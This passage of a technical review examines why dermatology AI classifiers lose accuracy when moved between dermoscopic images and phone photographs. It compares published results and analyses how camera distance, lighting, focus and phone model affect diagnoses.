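All four classifiers that Chiou and colleagues tested fell short of earlier published results on at least one measure, even on the kind of image they were built for. Two of them, ADAE and the HCI model, were dermoscopic classifiers. ADAE is a melanoma detector, and the HCI model is a network that Tschandl and colleagues trained on HAM10000.

| Classifier | Images used in the test | Earlier published result | Result on MIDAS |
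|---|---|---|---|
| ADAE | Dermoscopic | AUC 0.857, sensitivity 96.8% | AUC 0.82, sensitivity 96.9%, specificity 13.1% |
| HCI model | Dermoscopic | Sensitivity 58.7%, specificity 93.3% | Sensitivity 58.2%, specificity 77.5% |
| ModelDerm | Photographs | AUC 0.86, sensitivity 62.7%, specificity 90.0% | AUC 0.68, sensitivity 46.8%, specificity 79.0% |
| DeepDerm | Both | Three-way accuracy 72.1% | Three-way accuracy 43.3% |

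The ADAE figures are for distinguishing melanoma from everything else, and those for the HCI model and ModelDerm are for cancer in general. DeepDerm's three-way task was to sort lesions into malignant, benign and non-neoplastic (conditions such as inflammation). The comparison for DeepDerm is looser than the others because the 72.1% comes from a 2017 network on which DeepDerm was based. Still, DeepDerm's 43.3% is not far above the 33.3% expected from guessing among three equally common groups, even though some of its training images came from Stanford itself.

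ModelDerm's AUC fell by 0.18 on photographs, about twice the loss that Vollmer and colleagues measured when they replaced dermoscopic images with photographs of the same lesions. If someone had tested ModelDerm only on the dermoscopic images in MIDAS and compared the result with the published AUC of 0.86, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the dermatoscope, even though most or all of the first 0.18 would have occurred on photographs too. A classifier's poor result on a new type of image is therefore weak evidence about acquisition shift unless the classifier has also been tested on the type it was trained on, using images from the same patients.

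ADAE's results are similar, and all of them come from dermoscopic images. The program averages the scores of 90 trained networks. *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence for melanoma diagnosis* (Marchetti et al., 2023) reports that it beat the entries of 3,307 other teams in a 2020 competition, with an AUC of 0.949. Its AUC was 0.857 in the paper's own clinical test and 0.82 on MIDAS.

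ADAE's threshold is meant to catch at least 95% of melanomas. It did so on MIDAS, but only by flagging nearly every image as suspicious. The percentages work out to 94 of 97 melanoma images caught and about 825 false alarms among the other 949 images. The resulting specificity of 13.1% looks far worse than an AUC of 0.82 would suggest.

Some of those false alarms were other cancers, such as basal cell carcinoma, which counted as errors because ADAE is designed to detect only melanoma. But specificity was still just 17.0% when the team included only nevi, melanomas and related growths. Chiou and colleagues point out that ADAE is meant for lesions that a doctor already suspects are melanoma, while MIDAS includes any lesion that dermatologists chose to biopsy. Many lesions also had crusts, scratches or swelling, which earlier work had linked to more errors.

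All four classifiers misclassified the same small group of 27 lesions in every image they were given. Of these, 20 were basal cell carcinomas or early squamous cell carcinomas. The dermatologists' first diagnoses were right for only about half of the 27.

### Training on one kind of image and testing on the other

*Achieving Reliable and Fair Skin Lesion Diagnosis via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about a method for adapting classifiers to new image collections. The researchers first trained a network to tell melanoma from nevus on each of six collections and tested it on the other five without adaptation, so they tested every pair of collections in both directions.

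Two of the collections are halves of Derm7pt, which has a dermoscopic image and a clinical photograph of each lesion. The network trained on the photographs reached an AUC of 0.785 on the dermoscopic images, higher than the 0.690 that the network trained on the dermoscopic images reached on the photographs.

That difference does not measure how much either network lost. Wang and colleagues did not report how each network scored on the Derm7pt images of the type it was trained on, and dermoscopic images may be easier to classify. The photograph-trained network gained from the switch to dermoscopic images if it would have scored 0.70 on photographs, but lost if it would have scored 0.85. The paired images in *MILK10k*, which cover 48 diagnoses, would allow the missing comparison between image types. Researchers could train one network on the photographs and another on the dermoscopic images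 of the same lesions, then test each network on both kinds of image from a separate group of patients.

The rest of the results from Wang and colleagues give a rough substitute. The table below averages their published AUCs for each network, using only collections on which it had not trained:

| Training collection | Kind of training image | Average AUC on photographs | Average AUC on dermoscopic images |
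|---|---|---|---|
| PAD-UFES-20 | Photographs | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Fitzpatrick17k | Photographs | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Derm7pt photographs | Photographs | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| ISIC 2018 | Dermoscopic | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| ISIC 2020 | Dermoscopic | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Derm7pt dermoscopic images | Dermoscopic | 0.66 | 0.75 |

All six networks did better on dermoscopic images than on photographs, including the three trained only on photographs. On average, those three did worse on a new set of photographs than on dermoscopic images. None of them did well in absolute terms, though.

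The averages are not very reliable. A fifth of PAD-UFES-20 was set aside for testing, so only about ten of its 52 melanomas were in the test set, and AUCs on that set ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. Without it, the Fitzpatrick17k network does about equally well on photographs (0.71) and dermoscopic images (0.70), although the other two photograph-trained networks still do better on dermoscopic images. The collections also differ in how hard their lesions are to classify, and the ISIC collections may contain many easy nevi.

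Image size is a more serious limitation. Wang and colleagues shrank every image to 64 × 64 pixels to save computing time. In a dermoscopic field 14 mm wide, each pixel would cover about 0.2 mm of skin, so the smallest dots of pigment would vanish and the lines of a pigment network would largely blur together. The result is close to a well-lit, glare-free close-up, which a network trained on photographs should classify fairly well. Practical classifiers use resolutions that preserve this fine detail, which is unfamiliar to such a network and could lower its accuracy more.

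The same team also tested the networks on exact diagnosis. The network trained on Derm7pt photographs correctly diagnosed 60.8% of the Derm7pt dermoscopic images, and the one trained on dermoscopic images correctly diagnosed 54.2% of the photographs. A program that always answered "nevus" would score about as well, since nevi make up 59% of the collection.

### Why the two directions need not be symmetrical

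Changing the instrument changes how much an image shows about the diagnosis and makes the image less like those the classifier was trained on. Both changes hurt a dermoscopy-trained classifier when it is given a photograph, which lacks the structures under the skin surface and has glare and background that the training images didn't have. A dermoscopic image differs just as much from a photograph-trained classifier's training images, but it usually shows more about the lesion.

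A photograph-trained classifier may be more or less accurate on dermoscopic images than on photographs. It gains accuracy from the extra information in dermoscopic images but loses accuracy because they are unfamiliar. A dermoscopy-trained classifier tested on photographs loses accuracy both because photographs lack that extra information and because they are unfamiliar. There is no reason to expect the two classifiers' changes in accuracy to be equal in size, or even to go in opposite directions.

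The benefit g′ is probably smaller than g. A classifier trained without images of pigment networks has not learned what an irregular one means, so it cannot use much of what the dermatoscope adds. It can still benefit because the dermatoscope shows familiar signs, such as uneven colour and a ragged outline, more clearly than a photograph does.

The value of m′ could be large, because a dermoscopic image also omits some information. A large lesion may extend beyond the field of view, hiding its outline, and there is little surrounding skin for comparison. Removing the surface glare can also remove signs of scaling or roughness. The pressure of a contact instrument can make a pink lesion look paler than in a photograph. A classifier that relies on any of these cues loses information on dermoscopic images.

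This may be why the two experiments gave different results. ModelDerm has to recognise many inflammatory diseases and non-pigmented cancers, for which redness, surface texture and surrounding skin are often useful. The networks in the experiment by Wang and colleagues only had to distinguish melanomas from nevi, in images so small that most of the unfamiliar detail was lost. Neither team tested this explanation.

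*MIFR* gives some indirect evidence that dermoscopic images hold diagnostic information that photographs lack. Its training method pushes a network to produce similar internal numbers for the dermoscopic image and the photograph of a lesion, which favours features that both pictures share. Compared with a version trained only to classify, the full system's AUC rose from 0.840 to 0.919 on the photographs in PAD-UFES-20 but fell from 0.866 to 0.805 on the dermoscopic images in ISIC 2019. The paper attributes the fall to the loss of detail specific to dermoscopy. That is plausible, but the full system's other training goals, including one that hides skin tone from the network, could also have contributed.

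## How much of the loss lies in the picture and how much in the classifier?

A classifier trained on dermoscopic images does worse on photographs partly because it hasn't been trained on them and partly because the camera doesn't record some of the structures it relies on. More training can fix only the first problem. How much each contributes therefore matters to anyone deciding whether to build a better classifier or buy a dermatoscope.

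### Splitting the loss in two

Write A(s,t) for the AUC of a classifier trained on image type s and tested on image type t, with d for dermoscopic images and p for photographs. The loss from moving a dermoscopy-trained classifier to photographs is A(d,d) − A(d,p). Subtracting and adding A(p,p), the AUC of a photograph-trained classifier on photographs, gives:

A(d,d) − A(d,p) = [A(d,d) − A(p,p)] + [A(p,p) − A(d,p)]

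The first bracket, the picture loss, compares two classifiers, each tested on the kind of image it was trained on. It mainly reflects information missing from photographs. The second bracket, the mismatch loss, compares two classifiers on the same photographs, one trained on photographs and the other on dermoscopic images. If A(d,d) were 0.90, A(p,p) 0.85 and A(d,p) 0.78, the picture loss would be 0.05 and the mismatch loss 0.07, for a total loss of 0.12.

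The equation is true by arithmetic, but the names of its terms are accurate only if all three AUCs come from the same lesions and the two classifiers were trained on equally many images, with the same diagnoses and equally reliable labels. In practice, the training sets rarely match this well. Moleanalyzer pro, the classifier in the Heidelberg test, was trained on 129,487 dermoscopic images, whereas PAD-UFES-20 has only 2,298 photographs. A network trained on so few photographs would have a low A(p,p) mainly because of the small training set, rather than because of what a photograph shows.

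Because A(p,p) enters the two brackets with opposite signs, poor training that lowers it by 0.03 makes the picture loss 0.03 too large and the mismatch loss 0.03 too small. Photographs vary more than dermoscopic images in light, distance and angle, so a network probably needs more of them to learn equally well. If a lesion occupies a small part of the frame, shrinking the picture discards detail that the camera recorded. That would count as picture loss, although cropping first could prevent it.

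The mismatch loss can be too large for a different reason. Researchers often train and test a photograph classifier on pictures from the same clinics, so its training data, unlike the dermoscopy-trained classifier's, cover the cameras and patients in the test. The mismatch loss can also be negative. If a network learns more about lesions from dermoscopic images than from photographs, training it on dermoscopic images may give better results even on photographs.

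### Why the Heidelberg loss cannot be divided

On their 350 paired lesions, Vollmer and colleagues measured A(d,d) = 0.866 and A(d,p) = 0.780, a loss of 0.086. They did not test a photograph-trained classifier on the same lesions, so A(p,p) is unknown, and the division depends entirely on it:

| If A(p,p) were | Picture loss | Mismatch loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.016 | 0.070 |
| 0.80 | 0.066 | 0.020 |
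| 0.75 | 0.116 | −0.030 |

The Heidelberg results don't rule out any of these rows. Pairing the images holds the lesions constant, but swapping one image for the other changes both the information in the image and the classifier's familiarity with that type of image.

Vollmer and colleagues argue that a network trained on dermoscopic images learns finer features that it can then use on photographs, while a network trained on photographs cannot do the reverse. If that is right, the mismatch loss should be small or negative. But they also suggest that fine-tuning on photographs could reduce the loss of sensitivity. Both ideas could be true, since a network might do best by learning from dermoscopic images first and photographs afterwards, but their experiment did not test either one.

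### What networks trained on one kind of image show

Published estimates of the picture loss are easier to find than estimates of the mismatch loss, because several teams have trained separate networks on dermoscopic images and photographs of the same lesions.

In *Comprehensive analysis of clinical images contributions for melanoma classification*, Rios-Duarte, Diaz-Valencia and colleagues (2024) divided 914 image pairs into training, validation and test sets. They trained 20 networks on dermoscopic images and 20 on photographs, all with randomly chosen settings, and kept the network of each kind that did best on the validation images. The dermoscopic network reached an AUC of 0.869 for melanoma, and the photograph network reached 0.661.

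On MILK10k, the task is to sort lesions into 11 diagnostic categories. *DVM-SLC* (Çetinel, Gül and Öztaş Kara, 2026) reports an average AUC of 0.869 for a network given only the dermoscopic images and 0.763 for one given only the photographs. *JI-ADF* (Nguyen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison on the benchmark's 479 test lesions and found almost no difference, 0.807 against 0.799. On Derm7pt, *Pay Less On Clinical Images* (2024) reports an average AUC over 0.07 higher for dermoscopic images than for photographs.

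The last column below shows the mismatch loss that would remain in Heidelberg if each study's picture loss applied there:

| Study | Collection | Picture loss | Left over from 0.086 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rios-Duarte and colleagues | 914 pairs, melanoma | 0.208 | −0.122 |
| Çetinel and colleagues | MILK10k, 11 categories | 0.106 | −0.020 |
| *Pay Less On Clinical Images* | Derm7pt, several labels | over 0.07 | under 0.016 |
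| Nguyen and colleagues | MILK10k, 11 categories | 0.008 | 0.078 |

The four studies measure different tasks on different lesions, so their figures cannot properly be applied to the Heidelberg loss. Doing so would attribute anywhere from none to nine tenths of that loss to mismatch, depending on the figure used. Even the two studies that used the same collection differ by a factor of 13, so the figures depend on a lot besides the pictures.

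Rios-Duarte and colleagues had fewer than 800 pairs left for training after they set aside 119 for the test, and a network may need more photographs than that. The published percentages fit a test set of only 39 melanomas and 80 nevi, so the picture loss could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.3.

Çetinel and colleagues' photograph result is not strictly comparable with their dermoscopic one. They reran most of their networks under a stricter procedure, in which each of the 5,240 lesions served once as a test case, but kept the photograph-only figure from an earlier version of the paper, so they left it out of their statistical tests. Some of the 0.106 may therefore come from the change of procedure.

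Both MILK10k results are unstable because they average AUC over 11 categories, and each category counts equally, however rare it is. The five rarest categories in Çetinel and colleagues' data contain 202 lesions, 4% of the total, but have 45% of the weight in the average. If the test set used by Nguyen and colleagues has similar proportions, fewer than 20 lesions have that 45% of the weight.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a version without images, using only the structured records that accompany each lesion. Its average AUC was 0.796, about the same as with either kind of image. MILK10k's records include age, sex, skin tone and body site. ISIC also supplies computer-generated scores for visible features such as crusts and pigmentation, and the result would be less surprising if the network had them. Either way, a score of 0.80 on this benchmark is weak evidence that a network has learned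 much from an image, and the near-tie between photographs and dermoscopic images does not show that the two contain equal information.

The same instability appears when a network is given both pictures. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, such a network reached 0.866, well above the result with either picture alone. But in the study by Çetinel and colleagues, adding the photograph to the dermoscopic image lowered the average AUC from 0.869 to 0.837. An extra picture cannot remove information, so this fall of 0.032, more than a third of the Heidelberg loss, must come from the training or from chance.

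The Derm7pt figure has a different weakness. Its labels include the items of the seven-point checklist, a melanoma scoring system whose criteria dermatologists defined using a dermatoscope. A classifier is bound to do badly at predicting these features from a photograph, so the loss due to the picture could be smaller for the diagnosis alone.

In *Pay Less On Clinical Images*, replacing the stronger network with a lighter one lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points on dermoscopic images but only 1.1 on photographs. The stronger network apparently benefits more from the extra detail in dermoscopic images, so the loss from using photographs instead may grow as classifiers improve. This may help explain why estimates of that loss differ.

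There is one rough measurement of the mismatch loss, from the Stanford photographs in DDI. The classifier that Daneshjou and colleagues trained only on dermoscopic images had an AUC of 0.67 on them, and ModelDerm, trained mostly on photographs, had 0.65. Taken literally, the mismatch loss was −0.02. But the two classifiers also differ in design, training diagnoses and label reliability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the image type. DDI has no dermoscopic images, so the picture loss on those lesions is unknown. Running ModelDerm on the 350 Heidelberg photographs would give a first, imperfect value for the term missing there.

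### A network trained on both kinds of image

In an older experiment, Dascalu and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by training on both kinds of image, using 4,361 dermoscopic images and 800 ordinary photographs. One network in their system analyses the picture, another analyses a sound file computed from it, and a final layer combines the two. The AUC was 0.911 on dermoscopic images and 0.821 on smartphone photographs, a difference of 0.090 that looks very similar to the Heidelberg loss.

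The system was trained on both kinds of image, but only 16% of its training images were photographs, so some mismatch surely remained and the loss can't all be attributed to the picture. The two sets of test images also came from different patients and datasets. With 33 benign lesions in one group and 28 in the other, the published confidence intervals imply that the true difference could be anything from about zero to 0.19.

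Poor photography probably doesn't explain the gap. A dermatologist on the team had removed 17% of the dermoscopic images and 19% of the photographs because they were blurred, had very small file sizes, or showed ink marks or more than 15 hairs. Dascalu and colleagues attribute the gap to structures beneath the skin's surface, and cite their earlier finding that a cheap dermatoscope gave the same sensitivity as a high-resolution one. That finding suggests that sharpness is not the main benefit of a dermatoscope, though it involved no phone photographs.

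They then compared their system with human examiners, using a review from Cochrane, an organisation that pools the results of medical studies. The review concerns basal cell and squamous cell carcinoma, and fixes either sensitivity or specificity at 80% to see how much dermoscopy improves the other. The figures, as Dascalu and colleagues give them, are:

| | Gain for human examiners | Gain for the network |
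|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, with specificity fixed at 80% | 14 points | 9 points (76% to 85%) |
| Specificity, with sensitivity fixed at 80% | 22 points | 19 points (69% to 88%) |

Dascalu and colleagues conclude that neural networks do not narrow the gap between dermoscopy and ordinary viewing. The similar gap among clinicians is some evidence that much of the loss lies in the picture, because clinicians have plenty of practice looking at skin without an instrument. But the network's 19-point difference in specificity corresponds to only about six benign lesions. The human comparison also differs because a clinician who uses a dermatoscope has already seen the lesion with the naked eye. The Cochrane figures therefore describe what dermoscopy adds to ordinary viewing, whereas the network received one picture or the other.

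### What people see in each picture

In *Comparative and complementary diagnostic value of dermatoscopy and clinical close-up photography*, Müller, Wolber and colleagues (2026) showed human readers each picture separately. Online, 283 participants with varying expertise diagnosed lesions from 1,567 image pairs in MILK10k, with the order of the two pictures randomised.

| | Dermoscopic image alone | Photograph alone |
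|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| Specificity | 66.8% | 71.9% |

The readers were more accurate with dermoscopic images on melanoma and basal cell carcinoma but not on nevi, where specificity was lower than with photographs. Adding the dermoscopic image after the photograph raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by 52%, and adding the photograph after the dermoscopic image raised them by 40%. For a lesion that readers would get right half the time, the chance of a correct diagnosis would rise to about 60% and 58%, respectively. Photographs evidently hold information that dermoscopic images lack, so the loss due to the picture is the information the photograph omits minus the information it adds.

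On photographs, the readers' sensitivity was 10.8 points lower and their specificity 5.1 points higher. The Heidelberg network's results shifted in the same direction, with sensitivity 27.7 points lower and specificity 10.4 points higher. Medical readers are used to looking at skin with and without a dermatoscope, so unfamiliarity with photographs is a poor explanation for their result, and it may not fully explain the network's.

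Comparing the readers' loss with the network's gives a rough estimate of how much is due to the picture. The sum of sensitivity and specificity fell by 5.7 points for the readers and 17.3 for the network, or 12.7 after Vollmer and colleagues chose a better threshold for photographs. If the readers' loss measured what the photograph lacks, the picture would account for about a third of the network's loss, or just under half with the better threshold. These fractions are unreliable because the lesions differ, the sums depend on where each reader or developer sets the threshold, and inexperienced readers may miss dermoscopic detail that a network can use.

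Results for single diagnoses show the same pattern. Dascalu and colleagues cite a study in which dermatologists recognised 91% of basal cell carcinomas on dermoscopic images, apparently 34 percentage points more than on close-ups. The Heidelberg network's sensitivity for basal cell carcinoma also fell by 34 points, from 34 of 35 lesions to 22 of 35. With so few lesions, the exact match is a coincidence, but the dermatologists' result shows that a drop this large can occur even in viewers who know both kinds of picture. For squamous cell carcinoma, the dermatologists' advantage with dermoscopy was only 7 points, so the loss due to the picture depends heavily on which cancers are in the test.

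Networks trained separately on each kind of image give mixed evidence about which kind is easier to classify. *Expert-Level Diagnosis of Nonpigmented Skin Cancer by Combined Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a system trained on 7,895 dermoscopic images and 5,829 close-ups. According to Vollmer and colleagues, its dermoscopic network was better at diagnosing malignant lesions and its close-up network at diagnosing benign ones. Each network was tested on the kind of image it was trained on, so a mismatch in image type cannot have caused that difference. In the experiment by Rios-Duarte and colleagues, however, the photograph network had both lower sensitivity (51.3% against 79.9%) and lower specificity (65.0% against 80.0%) than the dermoscopic network.

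A classifier might be more likely to call a lesion benign when the picture is less informative, because most of its training images were benign. In Moleanalyzer pro's training, 23% of the images were malignant. With that share, a classifier with no evidence would do best to give every lesion a score of 0.23. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so it would miss every cancer and raise no false alarms. Weak evidence leaves scores between 0.23 and those that good evidence would produce. A network trained on photographs would show this effect too if its training images had the same share of cancers and it used the same threshold.

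Missing information alone should lower the scores of cancers towards 0.23 and, on average, raise those of benign lesions. In Heidelberg, scores fell in most of the benign groups too, which suggests that mismatch also lowered scores. This is not conclusive, because 48 of the 155 benign lesions there scored above 0.5 on dermoscopic images, and scores that high would tend to fall when information is missing.

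The choice of which lesions to biopsy may have lowered specificity on the Heidelberg dermoscopic images, and it could have lowered the MILK10k readers' specificity too. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out this kind of bias. However, this bias does not similarly explain the cancers that both the readers and the network missed on photographs.

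## Which differences in lighting, focus, framing and camera matter?

The camera's distance from the skin has the clearest measured effect on a classifier's output. Changing the phone alters individual diagnoses more than it alters overall accuracy. Poor light and poor focus very probably cause errors too, but the evidence is indirect and comes largely from dermoscopic images and photographs of eyes. There appears to be no published test comparing a classifier's output on photographs of the same skin lesions under different lights, or in and out of focus.

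### Framing and distance

On the MIDAS photographs, DeepDerm's sensitivity for malignancy was 30% at 15 cm and 17% at 30 cm, a gap of about twice the margin of error. Chiou and colleagues found that ModelDerm also did better at 15 cm, though the difference was smaller.

At 15 cm, DeepDerm recognised more of the malignant and benign lesions but fewer of the non-neoplastic ones than it did from farther away, so moving the phone back seems to have made it favour inflammatory diagnoses. This may be because a small spot in a wide stretch of skin looks more like a typical photograph of a rash, but the team did not test this explanation.

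The lesion's size in the picture follows from geometry. A camera with an angle of view θ, held at distance d, covers a strip of skin of width

W = 2d · tan(θ/2)

Take an angle of 65 degrees, roughly that of a phone's main camera, and a program that shrinks every picture to 299 pixels across, as Moleanalyzer pro does. At 15 cm the picture covers 19.1 cm of skin, and a mole 6 mm wide spans 299 × 6 / 191, or about 9 pixels. The table adds other distances and a dermoscopic field 20 mm wide, and assumes that the original picture is 4,000 pixels across:

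| Picture | Skin covered | Mole in the original | Mole after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone at 30 cm | 38.2 cm | 63 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Phone at 15 cm | 19.1 cm | 126 pixels | 9 pixels |
| Phone at 5 cm | 6.4 cm | 377 pixels | 28 pixels |
| Dermatoscope | 2 cm | 1,200 pixels | 90 pixels |

A mole 9 pixels wide shows little more than its overall colour. A half-millimetre notch in its border is narrower than one pixel. These figures are illustrative, and the lesions in MIDAS may have been somewhat larger in the frame because the team cropped images while preparing the collection.

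Squeezing a rectangular photograph into a square also distorts shapes. If the photograph is four units wide and three high, a round mole photographed from 15 cm comes out about 9 pixels wide and 12 or 13 high. *DermAI* (2025) describes a phone system for collecting skin images that reduces this distortion by cropping each photograph to a central square. Clinicians using the system also centre the lesion with on-screen guides and hold the phone about 5 cm away. The mole then appears three times as large as at 15 cm, but the main cameras of many phones cannot focus that close.

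If the program crops the picture before shrinking it, a 12 mm square around the mole is about 250 original pixels wide when photographed from 15 cm and 125 from 30 cm. When either crop is resized to 299 pixels, the mole is about 150 pixels wide. The crop from 30 cm still has only half as much real detail in each direction, because interpolation adds pixels but not detail.

Some evidence suggests that locating the lesion first helps classification. *Issues in Melanoma Detection* reports that a cropping rule improved a melanoma classifier whose training images came from three sources, some with the lesion filling the frame and others with it in a corner. *New AI-algorithms on smartphones to detect skin cancer in a clinical setting* (Kränke, Tripolt-Droschl and colleagues, 2023) compared two networks trained on the same 18,384 images. One, called "analyze", classifies the whole picture. The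 other, "detect", first draws a box around each lesion and then classifies each box separately. With 47 possible diagnostic categories, detect was correct for 88.35% of lesions and analyze for 81.74%.

Kränke and colleagues suggest that detect works better than analyze when one picture contains several lesions. But the two networks also differ in design, and detect was ready only for the later patients, so it was tested on 552 lesions and analyze on 1,155. Detect had a smaller advantage in separating benign from other lesions, with a sensitivity of 96.4% against 95.35% for analyze and a specificity of 94.85% against 90.32%.

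ModelDerm also detects the lesion before classifying it, which may be why distance affected it less than it affected DeepDerm. Detection failed in 98 of the 3,162 MIDAS images, and Chiou and colleagues left those images out of ModelDerm's results.

Cropping could be tested directly by running DeepDerm on the 30 cm photographs cropped to the area visible at 15 cm. If its sensitivity rose from 17% to 30%, the lesion's small size in the frame and the extra background would explain the loss. If its sensitivity did not change, missing detail would be the more likely cause.

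Background that isn't skin may itself make a classifier less accurate. Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, tested a Google network on about 2,500 cases from clinics around San Francisco, most of them rashes, infections and other non-tumour conditions. Of the image faults they examined, only large non-skin areas were associated with more errors.

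### Lighting and colour

Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each is roughly the light that falls on the skin, multiplied by the share the skin reflects and by the camera's gain for that colour, plus any glare. The network receives only these values, and a yellow lamp can produce the same ones as yellower skin.

Automatic white balance adjusts the red, green and blue gains to compensate for the colour of the lamp. A simple version, Gray World, assumes that the colours in a scene average out to grey, which is wrong when skin fills the picture. Suppose the average pixel is (180, 140, 120) and a brown mole is (110, 70, 50). Gray World multiplies the three colours by 0.81, 1.05 and 1.22 to make their averages equal, and the mole becomes (90, 73, 61), a much greyer brown. If the photographer steps back and a blue shirt enters the frame, the gains change again, although the mole and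 the lamp are the same. Phones use more elaborate rules, but they also have to estimate the lamp's colour from what is in view.

An ordinary image file can't store a value above 255, so if overexposure pushes two shades of pink past that limit, both are recorded as 255 and no later correction can recover the difference. In a picture that is too dark, random sensor noise obscures small differences between browns. Glare covers part of the lesion with the lamp's colour and can completely hide the pigment there.

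Dugonik, Golob and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Digital Image Quality for Improved Skin Cancer Detection*, measured how far cameras get colours wrong. They photographed a chart of 24 known colours with an iPhone 13, a Samsung Galaxy S24 and several larger cameras. They then calculated the distance between each true and recorded colour:

ΔE = √(ΔL² + Δa² + Δb²)

ΔE measures the difference between two colours from their lightness (L), their position between green and red (a), and their position between blue and yellow (b). People can see a difference when ΔE is above about 1. The devices differed significantly, and the lamps in dermatoscopes added further errors. Setting the white balance from a neutral grey card reduced the errors but did not remove them. Dugonik and colleagues note that there is no official tolerance for colour errors in skin images. Their experiment involved no classifier,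 so it doesn't show how large a colour error must be to change a diagnosis.

Even dermoscopic images do not record colour reliably. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* found that skin colours taken from dermoscopic images correlated poorly with readings from a colorimeter, an instrument that measures colour directly.

Software can also correct colours after the picture is taken. Shades of Gray, a refinement of Gray World, raises the pixel values to a power before averaging them, which gives bright areas more weight in the estimate of the lamp's colour. *Issues in Melanoma Detection* cites a comparison of four such methods on dermoscopic images. All four improved the sensitivity and specificity of a melanoma classifier, and Shades of Gray did best. This is the most direct evidence here that colour differences between images cause errors. A dermatoscope supplies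 its own light and suppresses glare, so colour differences could cause more errors on phone photographs, but correction could also work less well when clothing or furniture is in view.

*Automatic skin disease diagnosis using deep learning* applies Shades of Gray colour correction to smartphone photographs taken under different lights. Its network then correctly classified 59 of 60 test images as normal or abnormal skin. This is an easier task than telling a melanoma from a mole, and it is unclear from the score alone how much the colour correction contributed.

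The closest evidence on exposure comes from photographs of eyes. *DeepMonitoring* describes a system that sorts smartphone photographs of the cornea into keratitis (inflammation of the cornea), other abnormalities and normal. The system correctly classified 68.3% of overexposed photographs and 60.0% of underexposed ones. Its AUCs for the three categories were all above 0.97 on high-quality photographs and 0.64 to 0.85 on low-quality photographs of all kinds. A cornea is wet and curved and reflects light far more than skin does, so these figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect on a mole.

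### Focus

An out-of-focus lens spreads the light from each point of skin over a small disc, and hand movement spreads it along a line. Both mix neighbouring pixels, so fine detail such as thin lines and sharp borders disappears first, while the lesion's overall colour and size remain.

How much blur matters depends on the framing. Suppose the blur spreads each point over 20 of the 4,000 pixels across the original picture, or about 1 mm of skin at 15 cm. Shrinking the whole picture to 299 pixels reduces the blur to 1.5 pixels, so it removes little detail beyond what the shrinking already removes. After the 12 mm crop, the same blur is 24 pixels wide on a mole 150 pixels wide. Cropping therefore recovers detail only if the lesion was in focus.

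A sharp photograph taken from too far away can look much like a blurred close-up once the lesion is enlarged. *Beyond Blur* measures image quality by how clearly a photograph shows the micro-relief, the fine pattern of lines on the skin surface. It scores close and distant views differently because crisp skin texture indicates good quality in a close-up but not in a picture of a whole body region.

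The best evidence on natural blur in skin images comes from dermoscopy. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five designs on the ISIC 2019 collection, arranging the training so that each image was also used for testing. All five designs misclassified the same 823 images. If the errors had been random, the expected number would have been at most three.

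Six dermatologists, each with over 20 years of experience, then examined 190 of these difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. Their accuracy was 29.6% on the difficult images and 66.2% on the others. They also flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise of poor quality, and these were more common in the difficult group.

Cino and colleagues call image quality "a primary driver" of the shared failures in their abstract, which seems too strong. Even if every network failed on all 18 images that the dermatologists flagged for poor quality, those images would make up only 9.5% of the shared failures. Most of the rest probably showed lesions that were hard to classify. The paper's conclusion, that quality "partially explained" the errors, fits the numbers better. Images in public dermoscopic collections have usually passed some selection, so blur could account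 for more of the errors on unselected phone photographs.

The system was right on 56.7% of defocused cornea photographs, slightly below its accuracy on overexposed and underexposed ones. The confidence intervals extend about 12 points either way and overlap heavily, so the experiment cannot show whether poor focus or poor exposure reduces accuracy more.

Blur may be fairly uncommon in photographs that patients take to show a doctor. *Assessment of Quality and Utility of Patient-Taken Smartphone Photographs of Atopic Dermatitis* examined one photograph from each of 71 patients with eczema and found that six photographs were blurred. But eczema patches are large, and a phone's autofocus can more easily miss a small pale bump.

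### Camera

Phones differ in sensor, lens, white balance, and how strongly their software sharpens edges and smooths away noise. In the best-controlled comparisons, each camera had a dermoscopic lens attached, which fixes the distance and supplies the light. These comparisons probably understate the differences between phones used without the attachment.

*Assessment of Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm to Detect Melanoma* (Phillips et al., 2019) tested a classifier called DERM at seven UK hospitals with three cameras. On biopsied lesions, its AUC for melanoma was 0.901 with an iPhone 6s, 0.858 with a Samsung Galaxy S6 and 0.869 with a digital single-lens reflex camera. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order may be due to chance, but the reflex camera had no obvious advantage over the phones. More than half of the 1,550 lesion images were missing or unsuitable for analysis,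 and the AUCs would not reflect any difference between cameras in how many images were unusable.

A later test of the same product found similar AUCs on three phones. In *Effectiveness of an image analyzing AI-based Digital Health Technology*, Marsden, Morgan and colleagues (2023) photographed 611 suspicious lesions with an iPhone 6S, an iPhone 11 and a Samsung Galaxy S10, each with the same type of dermoscopic lens. For squamous cell carcinoma among biopsied lesions, the AUC was just under 0.89 on both iPhones and 0.85 on the Samsung. For basal cell carcinoma, it was about 0.90 on the iPhones and 0.87 on the Samsung.

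Yet DERM's labels for photographs of the same lesion matched only 72.9% of the time between the iPhone 6S and the iPhone 11. They matched for 60.3% of lesions between the iPhone 6S and the Samsung, and for 61.7% between the iPhone 11 and the Samsung. DERM's labels include several cancers, precancerous conditions, atypical moles and benign lesions. It gives a lesion the most serious label whose score passes that label's threshold, so a slight change in one score can change the label. Many of the disagreements may have been between two kinds of cancer, which would matter less than a switch from cancer to benign.

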